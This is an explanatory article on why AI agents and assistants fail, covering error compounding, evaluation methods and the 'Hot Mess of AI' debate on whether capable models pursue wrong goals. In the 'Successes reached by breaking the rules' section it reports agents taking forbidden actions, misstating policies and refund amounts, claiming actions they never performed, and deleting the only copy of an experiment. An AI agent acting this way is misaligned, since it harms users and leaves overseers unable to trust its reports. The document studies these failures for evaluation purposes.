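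Differences between tasks also complicate a dispute about whether agents fail more often as a run goes on. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need to do the work. In 2026, he concluded that the risk probably falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that plotting success rates against task length cannot settle the question. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% risk, then 50% of runs fail in the first hour. Most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so only 18% of the remaining runs fail in the second hour, although the risk for each kind of task has not changed.

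Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. Each compared accuracy on the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. Accuracy was always lower in the longer task. Longer lists of data in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. These results contradict the multiplication's assumption that step 1 is equally hard in a task of any length.

Agents can recover from errors, contrary to the other assumption, that any error is fatal. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs included at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed attempts took 12.

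### Departures from the usual tools

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) investigates what separates successful runs from failed ones when the model and the task are the same. It uses data from Toolathlon, a test in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as calendars, email and databases. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed.

For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of different tools across both. If the usual tools for a benefits claim are an income lookup, a rule lookup, a calculator and a letter template, an agent that replaces the rule lookup with a web search shares three of five tools and scores 0.6.

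Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a success rate about five percentage points higher. A call to an unusual tool also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

Lee interprets these results as evidence that random departures cause failure. The reverse is also possible, because an agent that is already stuck may try unusual tools. The timing fits that explanation at least as well, since good and bad runs had statistically indistinguishable scores through the first half of the run. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, place the decisive error at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The two findings are compatible because Lee's score uses only the names of the tools, not their order or inputs. It would not detect, for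 example, that a benefits agent had used the right tool to open the wrong woman's file.

Lee proposes stopping the lowest-scoring third of runs three-quarters of the way through and restarting them. The predicted gain is 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this gain rather than testing it, and assumed that restarted runs would stick to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do.

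### Successes reached by breaking the rules

A test that checks only the outcome can also pass a run it should fail. For example, the agent might correctly refuse the woman's claim but tell her that she has no right to appeal.

Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, introduced in March 2026, rejects such successes. A run counts only if it completes the task and passes six checks:

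- its actions follow the organisation's policy
- its statements about the policy are true
- it did what it told the user it had done
- it reported data from its tools correctly
- it respected the user's wishes
- it answered the user's questions

The researchers applied the checks to three models on τ-bench, the simulated customer service test, with four runs per task. The table gives the results before and after the checks.

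| Model and domain | Success rate | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% → 58% | 58% → 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% → 27% | 31% → 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% → 16% | 46% → 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% → 44% | 44% → 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% → 30% | 28% → 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% → 9% | 18% → 2% |

The checks rejected between 27% and 78% of the successes. Excluding rule-breaking runs also moved Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead of Mistral-Large-3 on the shop tasks. Mistral-Large-3 broke the rules mostly by misstating policies or data, such as flight details and refund amounts. GPT-5 more often took forbidden actions, and it sometimes promised an action without carrying it out.

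GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that it had rejected and agreed with 94 to 95% of the rejections. Most of the violations it flagged there were therefore real, but the review did not measure how many others it missed. The checks also give every violation the same weight, whether it is one misleading sentence or an unauthorised refund.

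Agents can do other harm that goes unrecorded when a run succeeds. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run scored as a success, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment.

### What developers report

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Nineteen said agents make the inaccuracy of language models worse, because errors build up over many turns. Seven raised errors that accumulate across the parts of a system, and one summed up the problem as "multiple agents, so multiple points of failure." Eight said it was difficult to reproduce what an agent had done. One of them had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The agent handled more kinds of request, but its results were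 less repeatable.

Their remedies often made the products less like agents. Fifteen developers limited how much the agent could adapt, for example by giving it a fixed sequence of steps. Fourteen added checks on its actions or results, sometimes using a second model, and five let the agent review its work and try again.

These are the views of 19 developers at one company who had seen errors build up in their own products. The interviews don't measure how often this happens or show whether the same model would have done better without tools.

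### When an agent can check itself

The same model can also be more accurate as an agent. Suppose it makes the right decision 80% of the time from memory. As an agent, it looks up the woman's income, looks up the rule and compares them with a calculator. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the decision is right 91% of the time (0.97³). The agent remains more accurate with up to seven such steps. Tools therefore help if they replace an unreliable step with a few reliable ones, as web search did when it halved the hallucination rate in HalluHard.

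Tools can also reveal an agent's mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' software engineering runs, the agents failed to catch their first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time. Yet they solved 72% of those tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to the quality of the feedback, but the two groups also had different tasks and models, so feedback may not explain all of it.

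Self-checking is much less dependable without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models asked to correct their own reasoning do not reliably become more accurate and sometimes get worse. Stronger models are not necessarily better at correcting themselves. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a model that made far fewer errors corrected only 16.7% of its own. Sinha and colleagues also told models to verify each running total, but this did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones.

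The agent also has to act on the feedback it gets. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). When signals appeared, agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs in that study. The sample contained only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

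A separate checker can help, but a general-purpose model may not be good enough. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of the software engineering and terminal runs. They then trained a small model, Scout, on labelled runs. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of terminal work, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a test of software repairs.

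The checker also needs a description of what the agent was supposed to do. Zhao and colleagues had a model monitor unfinished runs and flag those that were already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the name of the task and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It rarely flagged a run before recovery became impossible.

A late warning is little use if the agent has already paid the woman. Restarting the agent can add to the damage, because some systems let a restored agent repeat a payment, as Wang and colleagues note. The office should therefore run its coded eligibility rule on the official records before any money or letter goes out. If the agent checked only its own notes, it could confirm the same wrong household size every time.

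## Telling the four apart

The woman who earns $3,200 a month shows the office a reply in which the assistant told her she qualifies. The model may have learned the wrong limit, or it may have had the right limit and compared her income with it incorrectly. It may give different answers to the same question, and she may have happened to get a wrong one, or her wording may have caused the error. The supplier may have replaced the model last week. Even if the reply quotes a limit of $3,500, the office can't tell whether the assistant gives that figure to everyone, to two people in five, or only to people who write in Spanish, or whether it started doing so after the update.

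A success rate doesn't show which kind of failure occurred either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random just as often. To tell the failures apart, the office has to repeat the question and change one thing at a time.

### Five wordings, ten runs and two dates

Staff write the question in five wordings, each of which gives the household size and the income. They ask the assistant each version ten times, always in a new conversation, and repeat the test a month later, for a total of 100 replies. They use the same settings as the public website, since a lower temperature could hide variation that applicants encounter. If the assistant is an agent, they also reset its notes and records before each run so one run can't influence the next.

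For each reply, a grader records the assistant's decision, the limit, income and household size it used, and whether each written step follows from the ones before it. Someone also looks up the official limit on both dates. Recording only whether the reply was right or wrong would lose most of this evidence.

The table shows five invented results. The numbers are right answers out of ten for each wording.

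| Pattern | June | July | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong limit throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Valid |
| Split within every wording | 6, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 6, 6 | Valid |
| Split between wordings | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | Valid |
| Split between dates | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Valid |
| Right answers, bad steps | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Mostly invalid |

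A single wrong answer hardly narrows these down. Suppose the office considers all five patterns equally likely, then picks one of the 100 replies at random and finds it wrong. That rules out only the pattern with bad steps. The chance of the same wrong limit throughout rises from 20% to 43%, the chance of a split between dates rises to 22%, and the chance of each of the other two splits falls to 17%.

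**Same wrong limit throughout.** If every reply gives the limit as $3,500, the failure is a factual error. To confirm this, staff add the official rule to the input and ask again. If the assistant now says no, it lacked the fact. If it still uses $3,500, it is ignoring the rule, and adding more documents won't help. Staff should also read what the software already supplies to the model, because the wrong figure may come from there.

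**Split within every wording.** This is inconsistency between runs. The counts will rarely be exactly six, since a 60% chance gives anything from three to nine right answers in ten about 98% of the time. The recorded figures show where the split begins. If some replies use $3,000 and others $3,500, the model is guessing the limit, and adding the rule to the input should end the split. If every reply has the right limit but 40% of them call $3,200 the smaller number, the cause is faulty reasoning, and adding the rule won't help.

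**Split between wordings.** The overall accuracy is again 60%, but chance can't explain the result. If every reply had a 60% chance of being right, a wording would get ten right answers only 0.6% of the time and ten wrong ones only 0.01% of the time. The assistant is therefore inconsistent across wordings. Staff can write new versions that each change one feature, such as the language or the spelling, to find which one matters.

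They first need to check that the failing wordings mean the same thing. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) warns that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. If two wordings use "take-home pay" and the other three use "income", the assistant may be answering two different questions correctly.

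**If the answers differ between dates** but the official limit is the same on both, this is drift. If the supplier still offers the June version of the model, running the question on it shows whether the new version is responsible. A paired comparison on a larger panel of questions shows how far the change extends.

**Right answers, bad steps.** An assistant can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and counting right answers won't reveal this. Suppose the assistant correctly refuses the woman but gives as its reason that most families with two children earn too much. Staff can confirm the fault by testing a family with two children and an income of $2,900, which the same argument would wrongly refuse. Even if the stated steps are valid, they may not have produced the answer, so staff should also run the case with and without the caseworker's note to see whether the note changes the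 decision.

Real results will be less clear. The difference between eight right answers with one wording and five with another could easily be chance, and ten out of ten is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The test also covers only one household, and an assistant that handles this woman's case perfectly may still fail on a couple or a self-employed applicant.

### Cases that fit two descriptions

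Suppose the government raises the limit to $3,300 on 1 July. The woman now qualifies, but the assistant still says no. Its replies go from all correct to all wrong, as they do in drift. To tell this case from drift, staff have to compare the July replies with the June replies as well as with the correct answer.

| | Correct answer is the same | Correct answer has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives the same answer | No change | Outdated fact, a factual failure |
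| Assistant gives a different answer | Drift | Successful update, or a lucky change |

The difference matters for the repair, because going back to the June version of the model would undo drift but would not correct an outdated limit. The bottom right cell also has two possible explanations. An assistant that switches to yes in July may have picked up the new rule, or a new version of the model may have started to give a false limit of $3,500. Checking the limit it quotes will distinguish the two.

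Sometimes a failure is both drift and a factual failure. Suppose the office replaces its leaflet in July with one that contains a misprint. The assistant's behaviour has drifted between the two dates, and the new answer the woman reads is a factual failure because it is false.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes every consistency test. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and counted the errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

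Semantic entropy separated the varying errors from right answers well, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On repeated errors it scored only between 0.36 and 0.54. Checking against a second model was more useful. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. These models are old, and the questions were trivia and school science, so the exact figures may not carry over. But asking another developer's model is an easy way to find suspicious answers when the official rule isn't available. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, since both may have learned the figure from the same bad web page.

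### Systematic and random error

Systematic error recurs in the same form, while random error varies from run to run. Statisticians separate the two with a formula. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the share of right answers. The average squared error is then:

Error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The (1 − p)² term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average result falls short of 1. The p(1 − p) term is the variance, which measures how much the results scatter around their average. The two add up to 1 − p, the error rate. If the system gives the same wrong limit every time, p is 0 and the error rate is 1 + 0 = 1, all of it from bias. If 60% of the answers are right and 40% are wrong, p is 0.6 and the error rate is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4.

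Whether an error counts as random depends on what the tester varies. When staff pool all the replies, the variance is 0.24 whether the replies split within every wording or between wordings. The variance lies entirely between runs in the first case and entirely between wordings in the second, where an applicant who uses a failing wording will get a wrong answer every time, so the error is systematic for her.

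Staff can separate these sources by calculating the variance within each wording and the variance between the wordings' averages. An average of ten runs varies by chance even if the wording has no effect, so they should subtract this chance variance from the variance between averages. With a 60/40 split, the chance variance is 0.24/10, or 0.024.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, made the same kind of correction in a study of seven current models. The models estimated, for example, how likely a report was to be true. In separate conversations, they estimated how likely its source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful or careless. Suppose a model says that the source is 70% likely to be careful, and that the report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is careless. These estimates imply that the report is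 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% likely to be true, so the model contradicts itself if it answers 60% when asked directly.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted themselves by the same average amount, equivalent to about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should remove much of the problem. Gemini's also varied, but a larger part persisted in all three wordings, and averaging would not remove it. The two models' margins of error overlap, so this difference is tentative.

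Graham and colleagues asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for instance neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, they varied several times more between runs of the same wording than between different wordings. But most of that variation came from models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow tasks, and ordinary commercial models varied very little.

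Psychologists developed generalizability theory to judge how much a test score depends on the particular questions and raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade language learners, and notes that agreement between runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

The grader can also add variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three model judges rate the safety of 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and the wording of the judges' instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. On multiple-choice questions scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for 2.7%.

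A program can check the woman's yes or no, but the office will probably need a judge for the written steps. It should have a second judge grade the same 100 replies. Because the replies are the same, any change in the pattern comes from the change of judge.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

The division into systematic and random error is also central to a dispute about how advanced AI will fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January, asked whether more capable models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by making a mess of unrelated mistakes. They treat systematic error as evidence of a wrong goal and random error as evidence of a mess. Their main measure is the random share of the error:

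Error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all its errors are departures from its average behaviour. The researchers generally collected at least 30 replies per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

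Their firmest finding is that the random share rises with the length of the reasoning. It rose in every setting when they sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Hard questions take longer, so they also compared replies to the same question. Replies with longer reasoning than the median for that question had a higher random share than the shorter ones, but about the same accuracy.

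*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long argument may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. This would be a property of the questions, not of the models, and the experiment cannot rule it out. Under either explanation, unusually long reasoning is a reason for a welfare office to run the case again.

The findings on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, the random share of error fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, systematic error fell faster than random error, so the random share rose.

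A forum post from February 2026, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that in most of the experiments the random share stayed level or fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, it fell on four of five groups of questions. The post also called the word "incoherence" misleading, because a nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent.

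Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded that the term had caused confusion and apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post. He defended the research, arguing that two of its three main settings linked intelligence with a higher random share. One is the network that imitates a search program, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Neither measures the errors of a working language model. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and the random share as inconsistent.

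The measure also combines failures that the welfare office needs to distinguish. On the multiple-choice questions, the 30 replies came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, three per set, so the variance includes differences between prompts as well as differences between runs. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects more broadly that the single figure hides several failures with different causes and fixes.

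### The October re-measurement

In October 2026, Graham and colleagues reported a more basic flaw in how Hägele and colleagues calculate bias. The calculation compares the correct answer with the model's average answer, which is formed by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. When each reply is a single letter, it counts as near certainty for one option and almost zero for the rest. Multiplying many such replies gives nearly all the probability to the most common option. If that option is correct, the average nearly matches the correct answer, so the bias almost disappears and the formula counts nearly every error as random.

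Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine replies to a question with three options.

| The nine replies | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight with the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four right, three with one wrong answer and two with the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, higher than a model that spreads its answers evenly over all three options.

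Over a set of questions, the incoherence score is roughly the number of replies that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions ten times. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on 40 questions and is right eight times in ten on the other 60. That makes 120 replies that differ and 520 that are wrong, for a score of 0.23. The large model gives the same wrong answer every time on only 10 questions and is right nine times in ten on the other 90. That makes 90 replies that differ and 190 that are wrong, for a score of 0.47. The large model is more accurate and varies less, but its score is about twice as high.

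Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two replies to the same question disagree
- how often a reply differs from the most common answer
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

The comparison used the hardest fifth of a general knowledge test and three model families: Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. All four alternative measures were lower for the largest model in every family. The same was true on a set of difficult science questions.

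These results do not directly contradict the original study, because the alternatives measure how often a model varies or slips, while error-incoherence measures what share of the remaining error is random. Sohl-Dickstein had already stressed this distinction in replying to the February post. In the invented example, the large model varies less, but a larger share of its errors is random. That share rose mainly because the model learned the answers to questions it used to get consistently wrong, which is hardly a sign of growing incoherence.

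Using squared error instead doesn't remove the difficulty, and Hägele and colleagues report similar results with it. For a single question with a right and a wrong outcome, the random share of squared error is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p, the probability of a right answer. A model that is right 90% of the time has a random share of 90%, so this measure also tends to rise as accuracy improves.

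The study is therefore poor evidence that larger models behave less consistently. Its finding on reasoning length is better supported. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about for longest, which would tend to lower the score, yet the score rose. The flaw also applies most directly to the runs in which each reply was a single letter, whereas the commercial models in the study gave a probability for each option. Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the re-measurement.

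Tan and colleagues' counts suggest the opposite effect of size, because if varying errors become rarer and repeated ones do not, a growing share of the remaining errors is systematic. Their questions were fairly easy, and Hägele and colleagues also found that the random share of errors fell with size on easy questions. For routine questions like the woman's, a larger model will therefore probably give fewer erratic answers, and the office should worry more about errors that the model repeats to everyone.

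### Matching the remedy to the failure

Five common remedies each leave some of the four failures untouched.

| Remedy | False facts | Bad reasoning | Inconsistency | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | No | No | Between runs only | No |
| Majority vote | Only if most replies are right | Only if most replies are right | Yes, if the vote covers several wordings | No |
| Retrieval of the current rules | Yes | No | Only if the model was guessing the facts | Outdated facts only |
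| Checking the steps | Only if the checker has the facts | Yes | Only if bad steps cause it | No |
| Pinning the model version | No | No | No | New versions only |

Messing notes that a temperature of zero hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, and cites research in which accuracy at that setting still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. The setting also doesn't stop the model from answering differently when a question is reworded, because each wording has its own most likely answer.

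Voting reduces random error but not systematic error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. A majority vote of 11 raises accuracy from 60% to about 75% if each reply has a 60% chance of being right, but lowers it from 40% to about 25% if each has a 40% chance. In the case where the answer changed with the wording, taking 11 votes on one wording would not change the result, but taking one vote from each of the five wordings would give the right answer by three to two.

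Retrieval corrects a wrong limit but not a bad comparison of two figures. A step checker would catch the bad comparison, but without the official figure it would pass a valid argument from an incorrect limit of $3,500. It also can't show whether the steps produced the answer.

Pinning a version preserves all the model's existing faults, and it has no effect on drift within a long conversation.

The office should supply the correct rule and run the 100 questions again before it changes the temperature. If the model gives the wrong figure of $3,500 slightly more often than the correct one, and the office sets the temperature to zero first, nearly all applicants will get the wrong figure instead of only some, and repeated runs will no longer expose the error.
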